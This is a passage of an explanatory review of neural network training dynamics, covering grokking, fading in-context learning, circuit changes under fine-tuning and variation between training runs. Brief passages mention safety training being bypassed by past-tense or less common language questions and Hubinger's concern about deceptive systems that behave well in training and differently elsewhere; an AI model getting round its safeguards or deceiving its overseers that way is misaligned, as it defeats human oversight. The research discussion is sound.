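During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses both stayed flat while the network gradually moved from memorising to a solution that generalised. Test loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, removed the memorised solution. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty on complexity.

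The researchers found the algorithm in the final checkpoint, so looking only at that checkpoint would not have misled anyone. They also needed the final network to understand its history, because both progress measures depend on knowing its five frequencies. An explanation that started from epoch 1,000 would have described a memorised table that the finished network had largely lost. With enough training data, networks learned the general solution without a separate memorising stage, which suggests that the later circuit did not build on that table.

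### Why weight decay favours one circuit over another

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, set out a theory of why the memorised solution goes away. With weight decay, training lowers

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. Suppose one circuit memorises and another follows a general rule. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces the same confidence with smaller weights, and gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other.

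A delay occurs only if the general circuit is slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation where each circuit's strength was the product of two numbers, as in the two-weight network. When one of the general circuit's numbers started much lower, that circuit grew late and the simulation grokked. When both circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

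The theory also predicts how each circuit's efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so its efficiency should fall as the data set grows, while a general rule already covers new examples, so its efficiency should not change. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical size, below which memorising is more efficient. To test this, Varma's group trained some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise, and others on enough data that the general circuit dominated. Memorising took larger weights as the data set grew, but the general solution did not.

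The theory predicted that grokking could run backwards. The researchers trained networks on all the sums until the networks got every one right, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, an effect they called ungrokking. As the theory also predicted, the change was sharp and the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

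Networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but this experiment added no new data. Training removed the general circuit even though it already gave the correct answer for every remaining example, because memorising so few examples took smaller weights. Training can therefore remove a structure that causes no errors on the training data. Someone who studied the network at its peak and assumed that what it had learned would persist would be wrong about the final checkpoint.

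Under the theory, a lasting mixture of both circuits was possible near the critical size but not required. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six settled at intermediate test accuracy after a delay. One example run reached 83%. Many other runs stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more time.

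The main gap in the theory is that it doesn't explain why other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself similarly tends toward efficient circuits. They also point out that the sharp switch depends on there being no intermediate circuits between the two kinds. A language model has many circuits that vary in efficiency and in how quickly they form, so replacement there may be much more gradual.

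### In-context learning that fades

Grokking replaces memorisation with a more general solution, but training can also replace a general solution with memorisation. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained 12-layer networks to label an image of a handwritten character, given eight other images with their labels. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so a network could find a matching image and copy its label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 classes.

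The researchers told these strategies apart by giving the classes new labels, 0 or 1, at random for each test sequence. Memorised labels were then useless, so a network could beat 50% accuracy only by copying labels from the sequence. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. A 2022 study with the same set-up did not show the decline because its training stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

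Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect. Adding more classes slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes, similar to that in natural language. Singh and colleagues suggested that this might be why nobody had yet reported the decline in large language models. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the decline throughout the runs, unless the penalty was too strong. The penalty helped when applied to the feedforward or image-processing layers, which probably store the memorised labels, but not when applied only to attention.

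These findings suggest that the two strategies compete. Wider networks, which have more room for both, also lost in-context learning more slowly. When the data allowed only one strategy, extra width reliably helped networks to memorise but not to learn from context. So the slower decline in wide networks probably came from less competition, not from better in-context learning.

### The same heads under a new strategy

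*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), from much of the same group, identifies what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer, attention-only network given two labelled images per sequence. The final strategy was a hybrid. The network had memorised which label goes with which character, but it could produce a label only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

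Suppose character X always had label 24 during training, and Y always had label 25. A test sequence shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network must then label X. Copying the label shown with the matching image gives 25, and recalling the memorised pairing gives 24. Over training, the networks shifted from answering 25 to answering 24, and both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences. At the end of training, the networks did barely better than chance when the correct label was missing from the sequence.

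The change happened mainly in the first layer. Early on, its heads served as the previous-token heads of an induction circuit, copying information about each image to the label that followed it. Later, they attended from each position to itself instead. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads then turned each label into something like the typical image of its class, but could not verify this directly. If so, a second-layer head would still match and copy as before, but it would match X to label 24 wherever the label appeared, rather than to information copied from the image before it.

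They tested this by mixing weights from different checkpoints of the same run. After the initial plateau, giving every checkpoint the final second-layer weights hardly changed its behaviour, and the network still switched from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy on the original schedule. But freezing the first layer at any point largely stopped the switch. The second layer therefore worked in much the same way under both strategies.

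Here the heads stayed the same while the algorithm changed, the opposite of what Tigges and colleagues saw in Pythia. Tracking only the second-layer heads across checkpoints would suggest that the algorithm had not changed, even though the network's answers to the swapped test had reversed. An analysis of the final checkpoint would avoid this mistake if it also covered the first layer.

The final network's second layer depends heavily on its first, even though a single-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy. This dependence may be how two-layer networks tend to learn the hybrid, with or without an earlier period of in-context learning, rather than a remnant of the induction circuit. When the researchers trained a network on data that allowed only the hybrid, its second layer also became suitable for induction for a while.

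### How a later strategy can help an earlier one

Training eventually replaces in-context learning with the hybrid, so it is puzzling that in-context learning appears at all. Singh and colleagues found that the hybrid helps it start. On a task that only in-context learning could solve, a network trained from scratch got stuck on a plateau, but one given the second-layer weights from a finished hybrid network learned quickly.

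Those weights might have worked because the finished network had gone through a period of in-context learning. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a network trained only on the hybrid task. Its second-layer weights helped if they came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training, but not from earlier or later. Once the hybrid was fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even on data that allowed both strategies. The two strategies share the second layer and compete for the first, so the paper describes them with the game theory term "coopetition".

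They summarised this in a toy model. With single numbers in place of their vectors, its loss is

[(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

The first-layer part is a for in-context learning and d for the hybrid, and both strategies share the second-layer parts b and c. The last term penalises having both a and d. If μ and α are positive, the loss can reach zero only when dbc equals 1 and a equals 0. In the simulation, d took longer to learn because it was a longer vector, so a was almost fully learned before it fell back to zero.

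If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the loss to zero, and the faster one stays. This suggested that making in-context learning as accurate as the hybrid would preserve it. In-context learning did persist when the matching image in the sequence was identical to the query image, rather than another drawing of the same character. The same change worked in the larger 12-layer networks, though in-context learning had not fully faded in the comparison run either.

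The experiments show that the hybrid's slow growth was already helping in-context learning to form, long before the hybrid controlled the network's answers. This direction of influence is awkward for the accretion hypothesis. In-context learning appears before the hybrid in the checkpoints, so reading the stages in order would suggest that the hybrid was built on top of it.

### General solutions that are only temporary

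Gibson and colleagues saw a similar replacement in their transformers. When the training data contained enough probability tables for an induction circuit to form, but fewer than a second threshold, the networks later lost the circuit and memorised the tables instead. The time this general solution lasted was proportional to about 1/(distance from the second threshold)², so halving the distance made it last about four times as long. Above the threshold, the networks seemed to keep the general solution indefinitely.

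In these networks, the first layer attended to the previous state under both solutions, while the second layer changed from induction to averaging over the whole sequence. In Singh's networks, the second layer stayed the same and the first changed. So even when memorisation replaces an induction circuit, there is no general rule about which layer stays the same.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a task whose best general and specialised solutions are both known exactly. It was the same kind of regression that Hoogland and colleagues had used, in which a hidden linear rule plus some noise generates pairs (x, y). The rules either came from a fixed set of 1 to 32,768 or were new every time. The general solution, ridge regression, fits a line to the examples and keeps its slopes fairly small. The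 specialised solution considers only the rules in the training set and weights each by how well it fits the examples.

Suppose x is a single number, the training set has just two rules, y = x and y = −x, and the noise variance is 0.125, as in the paper. After one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.5/1.125 = 0.44. The specialised solution estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, since y = x fits far better than y = −x. The specialised solution is usually more accurate on the training rules, but it would be badly wrong if the example came from a new rule with a slope of 0.5.

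For sets of intermediate size, the transformers moved first towards ridge regression and then towards the specialised solution. Their loss on new rules fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues explained this with the Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity, which can favour a simple solution early and a more accurate one later. Ridge regression is simpler because it does not store the individual rules. Carroll and colleagues used the LLC to check that the two solutions differed in complexity as the explanation requires. The explanation relies on the same analogy between Bayesian inference and SGD that Vanessa Kosoy questioned, so the evidence for it is less direct than evidence from an experiment that changes the trade-off during training.

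In grokking, by contrast, the simpler, general solution comes last. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so the penalty on large weights determines which one remains, and the general one is late only because it is slow to learn. In the regression task, the specialised solution fits the training data better, so it remains at the end despite being more complex. The order of the two solutions therefore doesn't show which is simpler, because it depends on how quickly each one forms and how well each eventually satisfies the whole training objective.

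In the regression networks, an analysis of the final checkpoint would correctly find the specialised solution. Studying the earlier period explains little about how that solution works, but is more useful to developers who want to keep the general solution. They could stop training near the minimum of the loss on new rules, or change the data.

### Induction heads that become function vector heads

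A head can also change its role. When a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as finding opposites ("hot: cold, big: small"), some attention heads produce a pattern of activity that represents the task. Adding this pattern, called a function vector, to the model's activity on another prompt can make the model do the task without examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models of up to 7 billion parameters.

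They gave every head two scores. The induction score was the attention the head paid to the correct token in a repeated random sequence. For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted the head's average activity from unshuffled prompts, and measured how much this helped the model find the right answer. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the top function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads.

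The way these heads develop during training may explain this similarity. Many function vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function vector mechanism easier to learn, and that this mechanism then replaces induction. Alternatively, some heads may be well placed to learn both, and learn induction first because it is easier. Suppressing induction in these heads early in training, then checking whether they still came to carry function vectors, would help decide between the two explanations.

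A head that performs induction at an early checkpoint may do something quite different by the end of training, so a label assigned early may no longer fit. Heads can also be mislabeled in the finished model, because induction scores and function vector scores are correlated. Earlier studies ablated induction heads and found that models got worse at learning from examples. But when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and spared the top function vector heads, the damage in models above 1 billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still did serious damage.

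The correction came from a more careful ablation of the finished models and did not require their training history. That history does help explain why the two kinds of head resemble each other. In the larger models, removing induction heads still reduced the benefit of a longer preceding text more than removing function vector heads did, at least by the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. The disagreement over which heads drive in-context learning was largely about what to measure.

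### Neurons that matter only early

Naomi Saphra's comparison with the human tailbone fits some neurons in image classifiers fairly closely. These neurons respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as a particular breed of dog, than to others. Earlier studies found that ablating them in trained networks often does little harm, even though they look like obvious building blocks for recognising that class.

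Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class-selective neurons in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. These neurons appeared in the first few epochs and then became much less common, though they did not vanish. Ablating them early in training hurt the network. The researchers also found that penalising class selectivity early in training damaged the final network, while penalising it later had little effect on accuracy.

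The second experiment is more important because it separates a structure's role in the finished network from its role in training. The finished network barely uses these neurons, but training went worse without them. Ablating them at the final checkpoint would correctly show that they are now unimportant, while looking at what activates them would suggest that they are important. Neither method would show that the network had needed them to train well. Ranadive and colleagues suspected that the neurons were simple shortcuts available while the network was still behaving almost linearly, but they did not find out how these shortcuts helped later learning.

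Of the cases here, this one is the best evidence for the weak form of the accretion hypothesis. The training history explains why the neurons exist, and an intervention during training supports that explanation. The case is much weaker evidence for the strong form, because knowing what happened early in training helps little in explaining how the final network recognises a dog.

### What fine-tuning does to existing circuits

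Developers usually train a language model further after its main training run. Fine-tuning on chosen examples can teach it to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning can reward it for good answers. An explanation of the original model would still be useful if this extra training mostly adjusts existing circuits, but if it builds new ones, researchers would have to start again to explain the behaviour that users see.

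Two conference papers from 2024 supported the first possibility. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, by Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Versions fine-tuned on other material, including arithmetic, did this better but used essentially the same circuit. They had mainly become better at using information about the correct object's position.

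Jain, Kirk and colleagues, in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small models whose abilities they could control. Fine-tuning often seemed to remove an ability, but it had usually added only a small change on top of it, which they called a wrapper. A little more training on a related task brought the ability back. Testing only the fine-tuned model's behaviour could then seriously mislead researchers, while knowing how the model was trained would give them a good reason to look for the hidden ability.

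The same idea would explain some of the weaknesses of safety training. Biderman and colleagues review evidence that models can lose their safety training after fine-tuning on harmless data, and that people can get around it by asking questions in the past tense or in a less common language. These failures are consistent with safety training making only a shallow change that leaves the model's earlier abilities intact, but this behavioural evidence doesn't show which circuits changed.

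*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematical tasks that the original models did poorly, to leave more room for improvement. Fine-tuning kept most of the circuits' components but considerably changed the connections between them. Prakash's group, by contrast, had chosen a task the original model could already do reasonably well, so they were more likely to find fine-tuning improving an existing circuit.

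Later training can also preserve some structures in a model while changing others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after post-training. Facts were stored in the same places, and the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed. The direction associated with refusing a request did change, and the original model's version did not transfer well to the later model. An explanation of the original model would therefore remain fairly useful for understanding how the later model stores facts, but not how it refuses requests.

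There is some evidence that reinforcement learning both adds and removes structure. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that became important when models were trained to reason through difficult problems. Fine-tuning on worked examples gradually added such heads, and they tended to stay. Under a common form of reinforcement learning, fewer heads became active, and many of them later dropped out as the reward changed. Comparing the original and final models would reveal most of the heads added by fine-tuning, but it would miss those that came and went during reinforcement learning. The missed heads would matter to an explanation of the final model only if they had affected the structure that remained.

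## How much the result varies between training runs

Most of the experiments described so far followed one training run, or a few runs that differed only in their random seed. How far their findings carry over to other runs affects what the accretion hypothesis can offer. If every run on the same data ends with the same mechanisms, researchers could work out the stages once and apply that account to any network trained the same way, and a particular network's checkpoints would add little. If runs end with different mechanisms, an account based on one run could be wrong about another, and only a network's own checkpoints could show how its mechanisms developed.

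Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on the course of its training run. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger contrasted two extremes while discussing how likely training was to produce deceptive AI systems. With low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution whatever happens early on, so one can predict the result by asking which solution training favours overall, such as the simplest one that fits the data. With high path dependence, similar runs can reach very different solutions, and predicting the result requires knowing what the network learned first and how that affected what it learned next.

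How much the result varies between training runs can depend on what changes between them and what is compared. The result might depend on the random starting weights, the order of the training data or what the early data contained. Two networks might also have the same average accuracy but differ in their individual answers, their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs or their internal mechanisms.

### Forking a training run

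One way to find out when chance stops mattering is to copy a network partway through training and let the copies go their separate ways. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then mixed the two sets of final weights:

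W(α) = (1 − α)W₁ + αW₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, W(α) moves in a straight line from one network to the other. The researchers measured the error at 30 points along this line. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two trained networks. If the barrier was below 2 percentage points, they called the network stable at step k and the two copies linearly connected.

| Network | Training images | When the outcome became stable |
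|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | From the start |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | After 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | After 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | After 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | After 20% |

When Frankle and his co-authors copied the four larger networks before any training and trained the copies separately, the error on the straight line between the trained copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. This rise in error, called a barrier, was smaller when the copies were made later in training, but that could have been because later copies had less time to drift apart. To check, the researchers trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full run's worth of steps no matter when they were made, and the barriers hardly changed.

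When a network becomes stable depends on which error is measured. The percentages for the two largest networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, are based on test error. By training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested.

After the point of stability, with most of training still to come, the order of the images no longer affected which connected region of low error the network ended in. A general account of the rest of training might therefore cover both copies of the network, assuming that networks in the same region work in the same way.

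### What a barrier can and cannot show

In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, because the minus signs cancel. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the loss is ½, slightly worse than before training. A barrier can therefore separate two networks that do the same thing. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections has a similar effect in larger networks, so researchers often try to match the neurons of two networks before drawing the line between them. This is probably less of a problem for forked runs, because the copies start with every neuron in the same place.

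Two networks with no barrier between them can still rely on different features. Suppose a classifier computes w₁ × shape + w₂ × background, and in every training image both the shape and the background equal the correct answer, 1 or −1. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape, and (0, 1) only the background. Every weighted average of the two, such as (½, ½), also classifies the training images perfectly, so there is no barrier. But on an image with a shape of 1 and a background of −1, the two classifiers give opposite answers.

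Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, point out that any two solutions of a linear system can be joined in this way, even if they use different mechanisms. They conjecture that a barrier between two networks does mean that their mechanisms differ, after allowing for symmetries like swapped neurons. They proved this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. They count two networks as having the same mechanism if both ignore the same changes to the input, such as a different background. This is a looser standard than having the same circuits, since two networks could ignore the same changes and still compute their answers differently.

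To test the conjecture, they added small boxes to photographs. The position of each box revealed the correct label, and the networks learned to rely on it. They then continued training on photographs without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the new network usually stayed linearly connected to the old one and still relied on the boxes. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two and the network learned to ignore the boxes. Continued reliance on the boxes was easy to miss when testing only on clean photographs. In one experiment, 60% of the original photographs had boxes, and the researchers fine-tuned the network on 2,500 clean ones at a medium learning rate. It then classified 76% of clean photographs correctly, but only 24% of those with a box in a random position.

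A barrier is therefore fairly good evidence that two networks differ. The lack of one is weak evidence that they are the same, because the networks, like Frankle's forked classifiers, could still differ in ways that do not show up along the straight line.

### Early damage that later training does not repair

Changing the order of the images is a mild disturbance, since both copies still see the same kind of data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) instead blurred the early training images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. The idea comes from biology, where a kitten that cannot see through one eye during its first months may never see well with it. After a certain number of epochs, they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more epochs, so every network saw as many sharp images as one trained without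 blur.

If the images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network was permanently worse, with up to three times the usual error. When the images were blurred for just 40 epochs, starting at different times, the damage was greatest if the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was normally improving quickly. Later blurring did little or no harm.

Early training on upside-down images or scrambled labels left no lasting damage. Early training on random noise did some lasting damage, but less than training on blurred images. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because noise contains no information about real images, while blurred images train the network to ignore fine detail. The lasting damage also appeared with a constant learning rate, so it did not happen simply because the training steps had become too small for the network to recover.

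Measurements inside the network give a likely reason. The researchers estimated how strongly each layer's weights affected the output. After early training on blurred images, the top layer dominated. If sharp images returned soon enough, much of the influence shifted to the middle layers, as it does in normal training. If sharp images returned too late, the balance between layers hardly changed. The impairment was greater in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found the same effect of depth in networks that combine two sources of input.

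These experiments show that the final data do not determine the final network, even after a lot of further training. But they do not show that ordinary runs diverge. If blurring harms every network in a similar way, runs with the same sequence of data could still end up alike, and one account of the stages could cover them all, provided it included the early data.

Suppressing syntactic attention in the language model BERT for too long also had lasting effects, but that experiment changed the training objective rather than the text. Biderman and colleagues review 2024 work suggesting that language models memorise text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, and that early checkpoints of one model were the best starting point for learning to detect hate speech. Both of these findings show that timing matters, but neither concerns a deficit that persists after further training.

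Naomi Saphra told Quanta Magazine that she trained networks on informal social media text as a student. She found that an easy task early in training was "poison" for larger models, although it had seemed natural to begin with more structured text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*. She added that early events sometimes don't matter even when one expects them to.

### Fifty runs of small language models

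In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on ordinary variation between training runs of language models. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds per size. Including the original runs, there are ten runs per size and 50 in total, each with 154 checkpoints. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was shuffled into batches.

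Much of what the researchers measured was similar across runs. At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests followed a similar course for almost every seed, including a late decline in the smaller models. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' activations. The classifiers began to improve around training step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. These similarities are encouraging for a general account of when language models learn different things.

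Two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers whose loss suddenly spiked and whose accuracy fell sharply. To see what had gone wrong, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall size, then fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers entered one of the states too early, never made the usual next transition and later returned to earlier states. These deviations began long before their accuracy fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, so developers could not yet use the method to decide early on which runs to stop.

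The 410-million-parameter model's timing also varied more between runs. Even without the outliers, its first change of state came at about step 18,000 on average, give or take 22,600 steps, while the 160-million-parameter model's came at step 2,000 in every run. One model size can't establish a trend, but this result is a reason not to assume that larger models are equally consistent.

Models with similar accuracy also differed in their answers to individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Between seeds, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models all tended to give the same wrong answers at first. It then settled at about 0.5, which on questions with four options means that two models give the same answer about five times in eight. Two models that answer the same half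 of the questions correctly and pick at random on the rest would also have a κ of 0.5, so this level of agreement need not mean that the models work differently.

Comparing checkpoints within a run is more relevant to the accretion hypothesis. At step 10,000, a model agreed with its own final answers only about as well as finished models with different seeds agreed with each other. After that, agreement with its final answers rose, while agreement between seeds stayed flat. By this measure, only checkpoints after step 10,000 are more informative about a run's final model than another run's final model is.

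Van der Wal and colleagues did not compare circuits across the 50 runs. A 2025 study by Rivière and Trott, cited by Biderman and colleagues, looked for the attention heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of ambiguous words, and found that the layers containing these heads varied with the seed. So the same ability can appear on a similar schedule but in different layers from run to run, much as a circuit's components can change within one run.

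### Equally accurate models that follow different rules

Models with similar average accuracy can behave differently on inputs unlike their training data, and this difference matters more to users. Among the text classifiers that Saphra described in her essay, models in different basins differed in this way. The full study, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), started every run from the same pretrained BERT and varied only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

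One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat scared the dog" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words would label it as following. The models did similarly well on ordinary test sentences, which rarely expose this shortcut. On sentences designed to expose it, the models fell into two clusters. Those in the smaller cluster relied on shared words, while those in the larger one took more account of sentence structure, though they also used other shortcuts. Models within a cluster were linearly connected, but large barriers often separated models from different clusters. When the researchers tried to match neurons across models, they found them already aligned, so swapped neurons probably don't explain the barriers.

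The clusters also differed somewhat in their accuracy on ordinary test data, so the models were not perfectly matched. A third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, produced very few models outside the main group. Even so, the result is quite different from that of the forked image classifiers, which settled into one connected region early in training. The BERT runs split only after the main training had finished, yet they could still end in separate regions if they saw the examples in a different order. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may depend more on local textures, while understanding a sentence requires a consistent analysis of the whole.

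In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal differences behind such behaviour. They trained hundreds of transformers on simple artificial tasks that more than one rule could solve. All the models were perfectly accurate on data like their training data but followed different rules elsewhere. The researchers could use a model's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones.

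Attention patterns were linked to rules across runs, but ablation showed that some patterns suppressed the rule they predicted. Saphra, who worked on the study, told Quanta Magazine that comparing many runs allows much stronger claims than looking at one finished model. That seems right for finding a link, but researchers still need an intervention to find out whether a pattern promotes or suppresses a rule.

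### When chance determines whether a model learns a skill

Random variation can also affect whether a model learns a skill at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and others failing. One-layer models always failed. From three layers up, some models succeeded, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size.

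When training runs split into successes and failures, gradual progress can look sudden. Suppose that successful models score 80% and the rest score zero. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% as models get larger, the average score rises from 32% to 48%, but the typical model's score jumps from zero to 80%. The two groups also appeared in a continuous measure based on the loss, so they did not result only from all-or-nothing scoring.

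The researchers saw a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. Training these from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and trained the whole model further, with 80 seeds for each mixture of data. The mixture combined news with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the version with 500 million parameters, the result depended on the share of MMLU questions:

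- With 5%, most runs scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format.
- At 10%, one group still scored close to zero, while the other reached 25% or more, which is the score for random guessing.
- Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

The version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in every run with 10%. The models therefore varied mostly in whether they learned the format. They all inherited most of their layers from the same pretrained model, so runs from scratch might vary more.

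Path dependence for a particular skill can therefore be high when a model has barely enough capacity or data and disappear when it has plenty. A large model could learn common skills in every run while its rarest skills still depended on the seed. Biderman and colleagues connect these clusters with separate basins and different internal mechanisms, but the evidence comes from separate studies of different models, and nobody has yet shown all three together in one large language model.

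### High or low path dependence?

Within the range that van der Wal and colleagues tested, average performance and the rough timing of learning vary little between runs, close to Hubinger's low extreme. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs often varies more, but the runs usually fell into a few clusters rather than each reaching a different solution. This suggests that researchers could explain training as a set of branches, describing each branch once and then using a network's checkpoints to find out which one it followed. Fairly early checkpoints might be enough, because Juneja and colleagues found that models near the centre of a cluster tended to stay there.

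Small networks provide clear examples of both low and high path dependence. Ungrokking fits low path dependence, because networks lost the general rule even after they had learned it. Gibson and colleagues studied competing circuits that fit high path dependence, because slowing the growth of one circuit could change which solution the network ended with.

The evidence is much less informative about the deceptive systems that Hubinger was discussing. It is relevant because it shows that accurate models can follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs, and a deceptive system would behave well in training and differently elsewhere. But matching shared words is far simpler than pursuing a hidden goal, and testing that question would require many training runs of a much larger model. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that outside researchers can rarely examine even two such runs.

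## What training history adds to an analysis of the final network

If the strong form of the accretion hypothesis is true, researchers can explain a network by explaining an early checkpoint, testing that explanation on the next one, explaining only what changed, and repeating this until the end of training. The weak form requires only that checkpoints provide some useful evidence. Most researchers now study the final weights directly instead.

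### Explaining one checkpoint at a time

| Step | What it requires | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Explain an early checkpoint | A network simple enough to explain, and tests such as ablations | The explanation predicts the effects of ablations badly |
| Test the explanation on the next checkpoint | A way to find the same features and heads there | Predictions that were right before are now wrong |
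| Explain only what changed | A way to separate changed parts from unchanged ones | The list of changes is as long as a full explanation |
| Repeat to the end of training | Checkpoints close enough together that little changes between them | The explanation fails on the final network |

Measurements in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) show how comparing checkpoints might help explain induction heads in the Pythia models. After 1.07 billion tokens of training (step 512), the models had begun to form previous-token heads but were barely better at predicting a random sequence the second time it appeared. At about 2.1 billion tokens (step 1,000), they predicted the second appearance better by 9.7 nats. An explanation based on step 512 would fail badly on repeated sequences at step 1,000, and researchers could use that failure to decide where to look. But most of the new ability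 developed between these two checkpoints, so they would have to explain it all at once.

Explanations can also fail because a structure weakens during training. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model that Howe tested, the strongest induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Researchers who applied an earlier explanation to the later network without testing it would describe a head that had largely stopped performing induction.

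Testing only the changed parts is not enough, because a change in one part can alter what another does. In the small networks that switched from in-context learning to a hybrid strategy, the second layer worked much the same way throughout, but changes in the first layer reversed the network's answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method that estimates whether two networks share an interpretation. If it proved reliable on neighbouring checkpoints, researchers might save some work by skipping those where the explanation needs no revision.

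The tools for interpreting a network can also stop working as it changes. Barez and colleagues note that a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from the activations, gets worse when researchers apply it to a different checkpoint. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this drift perhaps the hardest problem in using such tools during training. But Goodfire also reports that a probe for hallucinations still worked after the model had trained on up to billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. This is the company's own account of one probe, and it comes from late in training, when Goodfire expects most of a model's structure to have formed already. Explanations are probably easier to carry forward then than in the first few thousand steps.

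To describe what a training update would change, Goodfire compared the gradient from a piece of text with the directions of labelled SAE features. The text showed a model doing simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on it would strengthen features for maths and pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So". This gives a readable summary of a single update, but only in terms of features the SAE already has, so it would be much less useful for describing a feature that was just starting to form.

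### How errors add up

Each Pythia run has 154 published checkpoints, so an explanation that used them all would have to carry over 153 times. Suppose its accuracy is the share of ablation effects that it predicts correctly, and each carry-over keeps 99% of that accuracy. If the losses compound, the explanation ends with

0.99¹⁵³ ≈ 0.21

or about 21% of its original accuracy. To end with 90%, each carry-over would have to keep 99.93%. Using only 32 checkpoints would leave 73% at the same rate of loss, but each carry-over would then cover more training and would probably lose more.

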